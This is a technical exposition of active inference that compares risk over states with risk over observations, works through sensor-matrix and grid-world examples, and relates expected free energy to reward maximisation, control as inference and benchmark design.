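Each column of an identity matrix contains a single 1, so the column's entropy is zero and there is no ambiguity. Multiplying a distribution by the matrix leaves the distribution unchanged, so the predicted observations equal the predicted states, C_o equals C_s, and the two risks are the same.

Suppose the three-room robot has an exact sensor and reads "kitchen". It now knows where it is, and "right, right" will take it to the kitchen, hall and study with probabilities 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. With the usual goal of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, all four formulas give the same score:

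| Formula | Calculation | G |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over states plus ambiguity | 0.129 + 0 | 0.129 |
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | 0.129 + 0 | 0.129 |
| Minus information gain minus pragmatic value | −0.5254 + 0.6545 | 0.129 |
| Expected energy minus entropy of states | 0.6545 − 0.5254 | 0.129 |

The information gain is still positive, but here it equals the entropy of the predicted states, so it measures only how unpredictable the robot's movement is. The robot will know where it is after any move, so it never has to go somewhere to get a clearer reading.

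An agent that observes states exactly may still have a reason to explore if it doesn't know what its actions do. Some versions of G, including those of Waldeck and Torresan and colleagues, subtract a novelty term for what the agent expects to learn about its model. If the agent already knows that A, the mapping from states to observations, is the identity, it has nothing to learn about A, but it may still not know B, which describes how its actions change states.

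### Weaker conditions

Other sensors share some of these properties without having an identity matrix. The simplest is one with swapped labels. If a wiring fault makes the robot read "study" in the kitchen and "kitchen" in the study, A is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in every row and column. Champion and colleagues call such a mapping "lossless". The designer only has to reorder the goal to match, so a C_s of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 becomes a C_o of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Reordering two distributions in the same way doesn't change the divergence between them, so the four formulas still agree.

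A sensor can also give several readings in one state, as long as no other state produces them. Suppose the robot moves between a kitchen and a study. In the kitchen, its sensor reads "kitchen, lit" or "kitchen, dark" with equal probability, and in the study it always reads "study". Any reading identifies the room, so the two risks are equal. The kitchen still has an ambiguity of ln 2, or 0.693, because the robot can't predict whether the light will be on.

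This can change the robot's choice. If C_s is 0.6 for the kitchen and 0.4 for the study, the compatible C_o is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Going to the kitchen has a risk of 0.511 and a total score of 1.204. Going to the study has a risk of 0.916 and no ambiguity, so the robot goes to the study. It avoids its preferred room because of a light that is irrelevant to the task and never makes the robot uncertain about its location. Compatibility also restricts C_o, which must give the two kitchen readings equal probability.

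The opposite case is a sensor that gives the same reading in the kitchen and the hall but a different one in the study. There is no ambiguity, but the risks can differ because the readings don't show how the robot divides its time between the kitchen and the hall.

The last case is the two-state sensor that is right 60% of the time. Its matrix is invertible, so the long-run frequencies of the readings determine how often the agent is in each state, even though a single reading leaves the agent unsure of its current state. A policy that matches C_o exactly must therefore match C_s exactly, and one risk is zero exactly when the other is. When they are not zero, the two risks differ and can rank policies differently, as the earlier example with this sensor showed.

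The table summarises what holds for every policy and every compatible pair of preferences:

| Sensor | Columns of A | C_o = C_s | Ambiguity is zero | Risks equal, so all four formulas agree | Every C_o has a compatible C_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0), (0, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Relabelling | (0, 1), (1, 0) | after reordering | yes | yes | yes |
| Several readings per state, no overlap | (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0, 0, 1) | no | no | yes | no |
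| Several states per reading | (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | no | yes | no | yes, more than one |
| Noisy but invertible | (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) | no | no | no | no |

The two risks always agree if and only if each reading can come from only one state. A reading then identifies the state regardless of what the agent believed or preferred beforehand, so the gap between G_s and G_o is zero. Champion and colleagues say that a designer who needs both kinds of preference can choose C_o freely only if A is a permutation matrix. That is right when there are as many readings as states. With fewer readings than states, as in the fourth row, the designer can also choose C_o freely, but C_o no longer determines C_s.

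A nearly exact sensor can't always be treated as exact. Suppose a sensor distinguishes two states correctly 99% of the time, and C_s gives the unwanted state a probability of 0.01. A policy that always leads to the unwanted state has a risk of 4.61 over states and 3.83 over readings. If the designer lowers the unwanted state's probability in C_s to 0.0001, the risks become 9.21 and 4.49. The sensor's errors alone produce the unwanted reading about 1% of the time, so a compatible C_o can't give that reading a lower probability, however strongly the designer wants to avoid the state. Sensor noise is negligible only if it is small compared with the smallest probabilities in C_s.

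### The argument from physics

Karl Friston and others have given a theoretical reason to expect the formulas to agree. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) uses the word "particle" for any system with a boundary between its inside and the outside world. The boundary consists of sensory states, which the outside affects, and active states, which affect the outside. Random fluctuations normally disturb all of these, but a "conservative" particle's own states have almost no random fluctuations, although the outside world may be noisy.

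The paper works with continuous paths, meaning whole histories of states over a period of time. In discrete terms, its argument for the equality of the two risks runs as follows:

1. Without internal noise, the particle's sensory history fixes what it does.
2. If we learn what it did, we can rule out every sensory history that would have led to a different action. Let p be the total probability of the histories that remain. Each of them becomes 1/p times as probable as before, so the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is −ln p.
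3. The history of the outside world also fixes what the particle does, so the same calculation applies to external histories and again gives −ln p.
4. In both cases p is the probability of the action, so the risk over sensory histories equals the risk over external ones.

An automatic blind closes when its light sensor reads "bright". The sensor reads "bright" in sun or snow and "dim" in cloud or rain, and the four kinds of weather are equally likely. When the blind closes, the probability of "bright" rises from 0.5 to 1, and the probabilities of sun and snow each rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is ln 2, or 0.693, for both the sensor readings and the weather.

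The two risks agree here, even though the sensor can't distinguish sun from snow, because the "preferred" distribution is how often the blind encounters each kind of weather, and the predicted distribution is the same one with some cases ruled out. If a designer instead wrote a goal that favoured snow over sun, the two risks would differ. The argument therefore supports the equality for systems whose preferences are their own long-run statistics, but not when someone has chosen C separately.

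A conservative particle has no sensory noise, so *Path integrals* calls the ambiguity term "redundant" as a description of one. According to the paper, applications keep the term so that the agent seeks out unambiguous situations and comes to behave like a conservative particle. This may be a sensible aim for a designer, but it means that the term affects an agent's choices only where the conditions of the derivation don't hold.

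A footnote in the paper suggests including noisy sensors by treating the noise as part of the outside world. For the three-room robot, a state would then consist of a room and a noise condition, such as "in the study, with noise that makes the sensor read 'kitchen'". Each of these enlarged states produces one reading with certainty, so the ambiguity disappears. The robot is still no better at telling the rooms apart, because the reading "kitchen" is possible in all three. Several states now produce the same reading, and in that case the two risks can still differ. The information gain also changes, because it now includes learning about the noise.

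*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), also by Friston and others, makes a similar argument about "precise particles". It derives G as the risk over external paths plus ambiguity, which corresponds to G_s. The paper answers the objection that neurons are noisy by arguing that the noise averages out over populations of thousands of cells. That is a reasonable defence of the claim that a body responds predictably to its surroundings, but it doesn't show that a single observation tells the agent which state it is in. For planning in discrete time, the paper uses a POMDP, which allows for noisy sensors.

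*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* assumes a "precise agent", one that responds deterministically to its environment, so its observations and actions are both functions of the external history. This assumption is weaker than the identity mapping because several histories can lead to the same observations. From it, the paper derives the risk over states plus ambiguity as an equality, but the version with information gain and preferred observations only as a lower bound. The blind's equality does not carry over because the precise agent's actions need not depend on its observations alone.

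The paper also warns against confusing external states with the agent's representation of them. This distinction matters to anyone who uses the assumption to justify an identity matrix. A complete physical description of the robot's building, including the dust on the lens and the angle of the sun, might determine every sensor reading. But the robot's model contains only three rooms, so the same sensor is noisy under that model.

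Even the paper's own example shows how easily the terms get mixed up. It uses a T-shaped maze like the one in Parr and Friston's simulation, with a cue that shows which arm contains the reward. The paper says that staying in the middle has higher ambiguity than visiting the cue. But in the maze it describes, each combination of location and reward position produces one fixed observation, so the ambiguity is zero everywhere. The cue does provide information, but ambiguity can't explain why the agent visits it.

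Champion and colleagues accept that the formulas agree for conservative systems but reply that this does not settle the general case. In most POMDPs, the state does not fully determine the observation. They identify the discrete counterpart of the physical condition as a permutation matrix, which describes few real sensors. Their reply is sound even for an agent whose internal workings are free of noise, since its model can still be uncertain about what it will observe.

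### Hard and soft goals in a small grid

Torresan and colleagues use the identity mapping in an experiment on how the form of C affects behaviour. Their agents have preferences over states, and A is diagonal and known to them from the start. They have to learn B, which describes how each action moves them around a three-by-three grid. Moves are deterministic, but the agents don't know this at first. They start in the top left corner and have to reach the bottom right.

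Each agent had 200 episodes of five time steps. The first step is the starting position, which leaves four moves. Only six of the 256 policies reach the goal, because the agent must go right twice and down twice in some order. The agents have no record of their past actions and infer them from their observations, so a policy's probability depends on both G and how well the policy explains the observations so far.

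Torresan and colleagues varied C in two ways. The goal was either hard, with nearly all the probability on one tile, or soft, with probabilities that depended on the number of horizontal and vertical moves between each tile and the goal. In half of the conditions, C also changed from step to step, giving the agent a series of intermediate goals along one route. They call this goal shaping. In the other conditions, the agent had the final goal at every step. Ten agents in each of the four conditions produced these results:

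| | Hard goal | Soft goal |
|---|---|---|
| With intermediate goals | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards | Slower to learn, with some failures even after episode 17 |
| Final goal only | Slower to learn, with a drop around episode 50, then at least 60% success in most episodes | Similar, with a deeper drop around episode 50 but slightly more successes overall |

Torresan and colleagues report that agents with only a final goal reached it 15% of the time with soft goals and 14.2% with hard ones. These figures appear to be shares of all time steps, since the paper refers the reader to maps of how often the agents occupied each tile. That would explain why they are well below the success rate, which was usually above 60%. An agent needs all four moves to reach the goal, so it can be there only at the last of the five steps, and a perfect agent would score 20%.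 On that reading, the agents succeeded in about 75% of episodes with soft goals and 71% with hard ones. Torresan and colleagues call the soft-goal agents "marginally" more successful, but with ten agents in each group the difference could be due to chance.

Agents with intermediate goals were more successful but learned less about the grid. They settled on a single route, whereas the agents with only a final goal eventually found all six and learned more of the transition probabilities. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the second group might cope better if something blocked a route, but they did not test this. They also note that specifying a full route may be impossible in a more complex environment.

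### Why poorly known policies can have a low risk

The agents with only a final goal often gave some failing policies a better G than the successful ones. Torresan and colleagues trace this to the risk term. When an agent has rarely tried a policy, its predicted distribution over where that policy leads is nearly flat. A flat prediction diverges less from a concentrated goal than a confident prediction of the wrong tile does.

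A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Let the hard goal give 0.92 to one tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. Let the soft goal halve with each extra move from the goal tile, which then has a probability of 0.33. Compare a successful route that the agent knows perfectly with an unfamiliar policy for which it considers all nine tiles equally likely at every step. The intermediate goals, where there are any, follow the top row and then the right-hand column. The total risks over four moves are

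| Form of C | Known successful route | Unfamiliar policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, final goal only | 13.90 | 7.62 |
| Soft, final goal only | 8.64 | 1.23 |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | 4.74 | 1.04 |
| Hard, with intermediate goals | 0.33 | 7.62 |

With a hard final goal, the successful route has a risk of 4.61 at each of its first three steps, because the agent is certain that it will not be at the goal yet, while the unfamiliar policy has a risk of 1.91 per step. The successful route has the lower risk only when the goals are hard and change along the way, so that a confident prediction can match C at every step. In the experiment too, G and the agents' explanations of their observations consistently favoured the same successful policy only when the agents had hard goals with intermediate steps.

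The calculation doesn't support Torresan and colleagues' recommendation to use soft goals to limit the problem when there are no intermediate goals. The unfamiliar policy's advantage is 6.3 with the hard goal and 7.4 with the soft one. Risk equals the average of −ln C minus the entropy of the prediction, and a flat prediction over nine tiles has an entropy of 2.20 whatever the goal is. Softening the goal doesn't change that entropy bonus, but it weakens the preferences that offset it. If soft goals did help in the experiment, a more likely reason, which Torresan and colleagues also give, is that they make an agent favour tiles close to the goal while it explores.

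Two other parts of the agent reduced the damage. Policies with uncertain results also explained the observations poorly, which lowered their probability, though not always by enough. The agents also chose each action by its total probability across policies, so a single overrated policy rarely determined the next action. When these safeguards failed, the agent took a wrong action and the success rate fell.

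The low risk of unfamiliar policies also has the benefit of encouraging the agent to try them. Once it has learned where they lead, their risk rises. For some agents, the probability of these failing policies declined from about episode 160. Torresan and colleagues describe the effect of low risk as an implicit drive to explore, in addition to the novelty terms that G already contains. An agent would therefore still explore if a designer removed the novelty terms to make it purely goal-directed.

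The experiment is good evidence that the shape and timing of a preference over states can matter a great deal, at least in a small grid. It can't show whether preferences over observations would have done better or worse. Because A was the identity matrix, putting the same numbers in C_o instead would have left the risk of every policy unchanged, including the misleadingly low risk of unfamiliar policies. Torresan and colleagues leave preferences over observations to future work. To separate the two kinds of preference, such a study would need a sensor that sometimes gives the same reading on different tiles.

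## Comparing active inference with reinforcement learning

The owner of the three-room robot could give it a reward of 1 for each time step it spends in the study, instead of writing a preferred distribution. A reinforcement learning algorithm would then search for the actions that earn the most reward. Researchers who compare the two approaches usually start from such a reward and convert it into preferences. They can define these preferences over states or over observations, and this choice determines which other terms remain in G and therefore what they can prove from the comparison.

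### Rewards converted into preferred states

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa and colleagues put the reward on states:

C_s(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′)), summed over all states s′

R(s) is the reward in state s, and β is a positive number that controls how sharply C_s favours rewarding states. With a reward of 1 in the study and 0 elsewhere, a β of 2.89 gives the robot's usual C_s of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. Substituting the formula into G_s and dropping a constant gives

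G_s = −βE[R(s)] − H[Q(s|policy)] + ambiguity

The first term contains the expected reward, which is all that a reinforcement learning agent maximises, and it is the only term that grows with β. Suppose the robot has an exact sensor and is already in the study. Staying there earns a reward of 1. A faulty movement would leave it in the study with probability 0.9 and in each of the other rooms with probability 0.05, for an expected reward of 0.9. When β is 2.89, the faulty movement matches C_s exactly and has the lower G_s. Compared with staying, it gains 0.394 from the entropy of its result and loses 0.1β in expected reward, so staying has the lower G_s only when β is above about 3.9.

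Da Costa and colleagues prove more generally that, as β goes to infinity, any action sequence that minimises G_s also maximises expected reward. If several sequences maximise expected reward, the agent chooses the one with the greatest entropy of future states. When there are finitely many sequences, a large enough finite β has the same effect.

### Why the standard scheme is optimal for only one step

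The best fixed sequence of actions can earn less than a rule that reacts to events. Suppose a robot has two moves left and always knows where it is. It can go to a storeroom, stay there and earn 0.6, or take a lift that stops at random on one of two floors. The study is to the left of the lift on the first floor and to the right on the second. Reaching the study earns 1, and going the wrong way earns nothing.

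| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Go to the storeroom | 0.6 |
| Take the lift, then go left | 0.5 |
| Take the lift, then go right | 0.5 |
| Take the lift, then turn towards the study | 1.0 |

A standard active inference agent scores fixed sequences of actions, so it never considers the last plan and instead goes to the storeroom. Replanning after each move doesn't help, because the agent has already missed the lift by the time it replans.

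With only one move left, the agent has no later action to adjust, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard scheme is then optimal in the limit of large β. For longer horizons, they attribute its failure to the way it adds up scores for all later actions, including those the agent would not choose once it knew its new state. In the large-β limit, the best sequence dominates this sum. The remaining problem, shown in the table, is that even the best sequence does not depend on which floor the lift has reached. If the agent always knows its state and each action has only one possible result, a fixed sequence is as good as a rule.

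The solution is a recursive scheme called sophisticated inference, which Friston and others published in 2021. It scores an action on the assumption that the agent will choose well afterwards:

G(a|s) = KL[Q(s′|s,a) ‖ C_s] + E[lowest G(a′|s′) over the next actions a′]

For the last move, the second term is absent. The robot therefore plans from the end:

1. On the first floor, going left has the lowest G.
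2. On the second floor, going right has the lowest G.
3. From the start, taking the lift leads to one of these two good choices, so its expected reward is 1.0. The storeroom's is 0.6, so the robot takes the lift.

The recursive scheme is backward induction, which Da Costa and colleagues trace to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess. They prove that in the limit of large β the scheme is optimal over any finite horizon if the agent knows the transition probabilities.

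Backward planning can also take much less computation. On a grid of nine tiles with four actions, an agent that plans ten steps ahead has 1,048,576 action sequences to score, but backward planning evaluates only 360 combinations of tile, action and time step. In *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023) use this kind of recursion and report reductions in computation of orders of magnitude. They combine it with a method from control theory for learning a preferred distribution when the designer specifies only the final goal. This method would help agents like those of Torresan and colleagues, which did worse without intermediate goals.

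In the current version of *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, from 2026, de Vries and colleagues tested agents in a maze where actions had random results. Agents that could react, by inferring an action for each state, did better than agents that committed to a sequence of actions.

### What carries over to partial observation

When the robot can't observe its state, it has to plan from a belief about that state. Da Costa and colleagues show that their result about action sequences still holds if the agent's inference is exact. In the limit of large β, the sequence with the lowest G_s has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent now chooses the one with the greatest entropy of states minus ambiguity.

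Their results for the two planning schemes carry over under the same condition. The standard scheme is optimal one step ahead, and a recursive scheme is optimal over any finite horizon. However, the published version of sophisticated inference generally uses approximate inference to save computation, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it. Da Costa and colleagues expect it to "vastly outperform" the standard scheme in most reward tasks. The proofs don't establish the size of the difference, which depends on how much an agent gains by reacting in a particular task.

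The theorems show that an active inference agent with preferences over states can act as a reward maximiser. But they show this in a limit where the entropy and ambiguity terms only break ties, so the theorems can't be evidence that they improve performance.

### Translating preferred observations into a state reward

A preference over observations always has an equivalent reward on states. The pragmatic value in G_o is the average of ln C_o over predicted readings. Replacing Q(o|policy) with its definition gives

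E[ln C_o(o)] = Σ_s Q(s|policy) Σ_o P(o|s) ln C_o(o)

The inner sum depends only on the state, so it can serve as a reward:

u(s) = Σ_o P(o|s) ln C_o(o)

Wei uses the same step to give active inference and reinforcement learning agents a shared reward. Take the two-state sensor that is right 60% of the time and a C_o of (0.8, 0.2). The rewards are

u(first state) = 0.6 ln 0.8 + 0.4 ln 0.2 = −0.78
u(second state) = 0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.6 ln 0.2 = −1.05

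These rewards are valid even though no C_s is compatible with this C_o, because a reward only has to assign each state a number, not a probability. A designer could turn u into a distribution by making C_s proportional to exp(u), which gives (0.57, 0.43). But this C_s produces the two readings with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, far from the original 0.8 and 0.2.

Translating in the other direction is harder. Given a state reward R(s), the designer needs a reward r(o) for each reading such that

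Σ_o P(o|s) r(o) = R(s) for every state s

For the three-room robot, with a reward of 1 in the study and 0 elsewhere, the solution assigns 1.8 to the reading "study" and −0.2 to each of the other two. These values average 0.6 × 1.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 1 in the study and 0.1 × 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0 in the kitchen or hall. With β = 2.89, making C_o proportional to exp(βr) gives "study" a probability of 0.994 and the other two readings 0.003 each.

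The compatible C_o for the same goal was 0.315, 0.135 and 0.550, and it made the robot stay in the kitchen when it had one move left. The new C_o makes the robot go right, because going right lowers G_o by 0.29. A designer who wants to preserve a reward should therefore solve for r(o) instead of multiplying C_s by A.

A solution exists for every state reward only if the columns of A are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted combination of the others. For example, a sensor with two readings might give the first reading 80% of the time in one room, 20% in a second and 50% in a third. The third column is the average of the other two, so any reward on readings gives the third room the average of the other rooms' rewards, and no choice of r(o) can make it the best room. Whenever there are more states than readings, some state rewards have no equivalent on observations.

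*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) states in a footnote that rewards over observations and rewards over states are easy to convert into each other. Converting rewards over observations into rewards over states is easy, but the reverse is possible only with some sensors.

### Treating reward as an observation

Many researchers avoid the conversion by adding the reward signal to the agent's observations. The robot would have one sensor for its location and another that reads "reward" or "no reward", and C_o would favour "reward". If c is the preferred probability of "reward", the translation gives

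u(s) = ln(1 − c) + P(reward|s) ln(c/(1 − c))

With c above one half, a state is better the more often it produces a reward.

The agent can learn these frequencies as part of A. Da Costa and colleagues describe an agent that keeps a count for each combination of state and reward signal. If the robot starts with a count of one for each signal in the study and then receives 8 rewards in 10 visits, it estimates the probability of a reward there as 9/12, or 0.75. When it is only 70% sure that it is in the study, it adds 0.7 to the study's count and divides the remaining 0.3 among the other rooms' counts. An agent that infers its state poorly can therefore associate rewards with the wrong rooms. Da Costa and colleagues also mention an alternative in which special reward states produce their signals with certainty and the agent learns the probability of reaching those states as part of B.

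The translation to u(s) is exact, so it doesn't rely on Da Costa and colleagues' approximation that the two risks are equal. An experimenter needs that approximation only when replacing one complete G with the other.

In their survey, Mazzaglia and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning, in which each environment supplies its own reward, with active inference, in which the agent carries its preferences into any environment. Treating reward as an observation combines the two. The agent has a fixed preference for the reward signal, and the environment determines which states produce it. This is convenient for benchmarks, but the agent's goal is now to receive the signal, and it values a good state only as a source of reward.

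### Planning with or without future readings

Wei compares agents that have preferences over observations with the best possible reinforcement learning agent for a partially observed problem, which follows what Wei calls the Bayes-optimal policy. This agent chooses actions based on its current belief about the state and anticipates how future observations will change that belief.

An agent that anticipates future readings uses closed-loop belief updating. For example, after the robot reads "kitchen", its belief is 0.67 for the kitchen, 0.08 for the hall and 0.25 for the study. If it stays put, it will next read "study" with probability 0.225, which would raise its belief in the study to 0.67. Another "kitchen" would lower that belief to 0.12. A closed-loop planner prepares a different continuation for each case. An open-loop planner passes its belief through B and ignores future readings,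 so in its plan the belief in the study stays at 0.25. Both planners update their beliefs when a reading actually arrives, so they differ only in what they expect while planning.

Standard active inference plans in an open loop but adds information gain to the score. A version of Parr and Friston's T-shaped maze, with its cue and its arms that the agent can't leave, shows what this accomplishes. Suppose the agent has two moves. Each time step in the good arm brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and a punishment of −1 otherwise, and the probabilities are reversed in the bad arm. An open-loop planner gives these scores:

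| Fixed plan | Expected reward | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | 0 | 0 |
| Enter an arm and remain there | 0 | 0.74 |
| Visit the cue, then enter an arm chosen in advance | 0 | 1.06 |
| Visit the cue and stay there | 0 | 1.39 |

The open-loop agent has no reason to visit the cue unless its objective includes information gain. With information gain included, the agent goes to the cue first and expects to stay there, but after seeing the cue it replans and enters the good arm. A closed-loop reward maximiser also goes to the cue first, but it needs no information bonus because it calculates that following the cue will earn 0.8 on average.

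Information gain is an imperfect substitute for closed-loop planning because it also counts information that arrives too late to use. If the arms were perfectly reliable, entering one at random would reveal the reward's location just as well as the cue does. The last three plans in the table would then tie at 1.39, and the agent might enter an arm straight away.

### The regret bound

Regret is the difference between the best achievable total reward and what an agent earns. Wei uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies rewards k steps ahead by γ^k, so 1/(1 − γ) acts as a rough planning horizon. The bounds are

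Open-loop agent: regret ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + (K + 1) γ R_max I/(1 − γ)²
Open-loop agent with information gain: regret ≤ the same expression − (K + 1) I/(1 − γ)

R_max is the largest size of a reward, and I is the average information gain under the Bayes-optimal policy. K limits how much more often the agent may encounter any combination of belief and action than the Bayes-optimal policy does. ε measures how far the optimal policy's actions fall short of the best ones by the agent's own standards. The limit on the loss from ignoring future readings grows with the square of the horizon, and adding information gain lowers that limit by an amount proportional to the horizon.

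Wei's proof requires several assumptions:

- Under the optimal policy, a new observation must raise the expected pragmatic value by at least as much as it lowers the information still to be gained.
- The value of ε for the agent with information gain must be no greater than for the plain open-loop agent.
- Every action that the agents take, in every belief they encounter, must have an information gain of at least 2 nats.

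The second assumption, that information gain brings the agent closer to the optimal policy, is part of what one would want to prove. The third is very demanding, because information gain can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible readings, so 2 nats requires at least eight readings. The three-room robot can never gain more than 1.10 nats, and the maze's cue provides 0.69. Wei describes these last two assumptions as conservative and acknowledges that in many environments the value of information soon falls to zero, in which case the agents differ little.

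The bounds are also loose. With γ = 0.9, K = 2, R_max = 1 and I = 2, the part that depends on information is 540 without the bonus and 480 with it. But the discounted sum of rewards between −1 and 1 always lies between −10 and 10, so regret can't exceed 20. Reducing the upper bound also doesn't guarantee lower regret. The theorem explains how information gain could compensate for open-loop planning, but it is weak evidence about how well any particular agent will perform.

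### Keeping information from crowding out reward

The strength of the preferences controls how much the agent will give up for information. Wei makes C_o proportional to exp(λR(o)), so that the agent effectively maximises

expected reward + information gain/λ

As λ grows, the agent behaves more like a pure reward maximiser. For example, suppose the three-room robot has read "kitchen" and has two moves left, with the readings valued at 1.8 and −0.2 as before. "Right, right" gives it a 0.87 chance of being in the study and an information gain of 0.14. "Right, stay" gives it only a 0.33 chance but an information gain of 0.30. The robot goes right twice only if λ is above about 0.29. Below that, it chooses "right, stay" and accepts a much lower chance of being in the study for slightly more informative readings.

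The 2025 paper *Active inference and artificial reasoning* describes expected free energy as information gain with added costs or constraints. That description suits an agent with a small λ, whose main purpose is to learn and whose preferences only limit how it does so.

Sophisticated inference makes the weight more important because it already plans in a closed loop. Wei notes that its pragmatic value and closed-loop updating would together reproduce the Bayes-optimal policy exactly, and that adding information gain disturbs this match. Closed-loop planning already accounts for how information will help the agent earn reward, so the information-gain bonus counts that benefit twice. This agrees with Da Costa and colleagues' result that the recursive agent is guaranteed to match a reward maximiser only when its preferences, whether over states or observations, are strong enough to outweigh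 its uncertainty terms.

### Control as inference

Some methods within reinforcement learning also treat planning as inference. In control as inference, researchers add an "optimality" variable O to the model. Millidge and colleagues describe the usual definition:

P(O = 1|s,a) = exp(r(s,a))

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and it has to be zero or negative for the result to be a probability. The agent assumes that O will equal 1 and infers which actions would explain this.

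Simple conditioning on success makes the agent too optimistic. Suppose a safe route always has a reward of −1, while a risky one has a reward of 0 or −5 with equal probability. The safe route has the better average reward, −1 compared with −2.5. But the probability of success (O = 1) is 0.37 for the safe route and 0.50 for the risky one, so an agent that initially considered both equally likely would choose the risky route with probability 0.58. It would also believe that the risky route had a 99% chance of giving a reward of 0. The usual correction is to let the agent change only its actions, not its beliefs about chance events. The probability of choosing the risky route then falls to 0.18.

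According to Millidge and colleagues, active inference and control as inference differ mainly in where value enters the model. Active inference puts value in a prior over observations, while control as inference puts it in the likelihood of being optimal. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) draws the same contrast and connects it to active inference's use of a biased model. However, an agent that stores its forecast and target separately doesn't need a biased model, so this difference isn't essential.

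Millidge and colleagues also report that control as inference has an ambiguity term that active inference lacks, and that active inference has an information gain that control as inference lacks. Both observations come from a single difference. Information gain equals the entropy of the predicted readings minus the ambiguity, so subtracting it from a score also adds the ambiguity. For fixed plans, with the same reward throughout and constants left out, the scores are

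| Method | Score to minimise | Always the first state | Each state half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −E[R] | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Control as inference | −E[R] + ambiguity | 1.45 | 1.59 |
| Preferences over observations | −E[R] + ambiguity − H[Q(o)] | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Preferences over states | −E[R] + ambiguity − H[Q(s)] | 1.45 | 0.90 |

The last two columns use the sensor that is right 60% of the time and the earlier rewards of −0.78 and −1.05. All the methods have the same reward and model, but preferences over states favour dividing time between the states, while the other three methods favour the first state. The two policies differ greatly in the entropy of the states they visit, but the sensor is so noisy that their readings are almost equally varied. If an experimenter found that active inference behaved differently from reinforcement learning here, the difference would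 come from choosing C_s over C_o.

Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, regard the optimality variable as just a way to write a cost as a log-probability. Their controller can instead treat the desired value as a future observation. Past observations are real measurements whose variance represents sensor noise, while future observations are goals whose variance represents how much deviation the designer will accept. In a simulation, the same algorithm estimated the state for 50 steps and then switched to control, where it reproduced a standard optimal controller.

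They conclude that active inference is control as inference with a partially observed state and a cost on observations. However, the version of active inference they examine leaves out information gain. This makes no difference in the linear models they simulate, where the noise is constant and, as Corva showed, information gain can't affect the choice.

*Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) also multiplies a model of future observations by a preferred distribution over them and infers the actions. The paper notes that this approach needs no explicit reward function, but the designer still has to supply the preferred distribution, and its logarithm functions as a reward.

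### Separating planning from information-seeking

*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding entropy terms to the variational free energy turns ordinary inference into active inference. Its model allows preferences over states and observations at the same time.

| Terms added to the free energy | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| None | Ordinary inference, which can be too optimistic |
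| Entropy of the action given the state | Maximises expected reward |
| The above, minus the entropy of the next state given the state and action | Minimises risk |
| The above, plus ambiguity and minus novelty | Minimises the full expected free energy |

The first addition changes how the agent plans, and the later ones change what it values. The planning change produces a rule that selects an action for each state without assuming lucky outcomes. Earlier work by some of the same researchers included the expected free energy terms but not this planning correction, and they now argue that an agent needs both. In three grid worlds, the complete method outperformed versions that lacked either part. Some of these worlds had actions that were useful only for learning about the model's parameters, and an earlier algorithm without the joint method failed to find those actions.

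The resulting rule depends on the state, but a partially observing agent won't know the state when it has to act. Wei shows that a related way of calculating expected free energy implicitly assumes that future states will be visible, and therefore overestimates how well the agent will do. The same problem seems to apply here. The experiments are still useful for comparisons, because they measure the effects of the planning correction and the information terms separately, rather than as a single effect of "active inference".

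### What a fair benchmark must hold fixed

Published comparisons don't always give both agents the same abilities. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (Kuhn, 2025) discusses a comparison in a T-shaped maze where the agent could not leave an arm after entering it. The agent that maximised expected utility did very badly, supposedly because it didn't value the information in the cue. Kuhn points out that a utility maximiser that can act on the cue expects a reward of 1 from visiting it first and 0 from guessing, so it should visit the cue. The original comparison therefore penalised the utility maximiser for poor planning. A fair test would combine each kind of objective with both open-loop and closed-loop planning, and give all the agents the same horizon and computing time.

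The reward must also have the same shape for both agents. Kuhn gives the example of a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The first is 1 km high and the climb succeeds with probability 0.6. The second is 1.5 km high and the climb succeeds with probability 0.4. A failed climb earns nothing. Both have an expected height of 0.6 km, and their outcomes have the same entropy, so an active inference agent with C_s proportional to exp(height) is indifferent. An economist could represent a cautious paraglider with a utility equal to the square root of height, which gives expected utilities of 0.60 and 0.49. Kuhn presents this as a case where expected utility may do better. But an active inference agent with C_s proportional to exp(utility) would also choose the first mountain, so the difference comes from the preferences the agents were given.

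Multiplying every reward by ten leaves a reward maximiser's best policy unchanged, but it makes an active inference agent give less weight to entropy and information relative to reward. Experimenters should therefore report results for a range of β or λ, or tune it as carefully as they tune the reinforcement learning agent's exploration. Da Costa and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which active inference behaved much like a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent that explores by sampling from its beliefs about the environment. Such an agent is a better baseline than one that never explores deliberately.

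Both agents should also have the same information about the goal and the environment. If one has the correct A and B and the other must learn them, the benchmark partly measures the value of that knowledge. When the task defines reward on states, an agent with preferences over observations can have an equivalent goal only if r(o) exists. Otherwise the agents pursue different goals, and a lower score for the active inference agent might only show that the task's reward could not be expressed as preferences over its observations.

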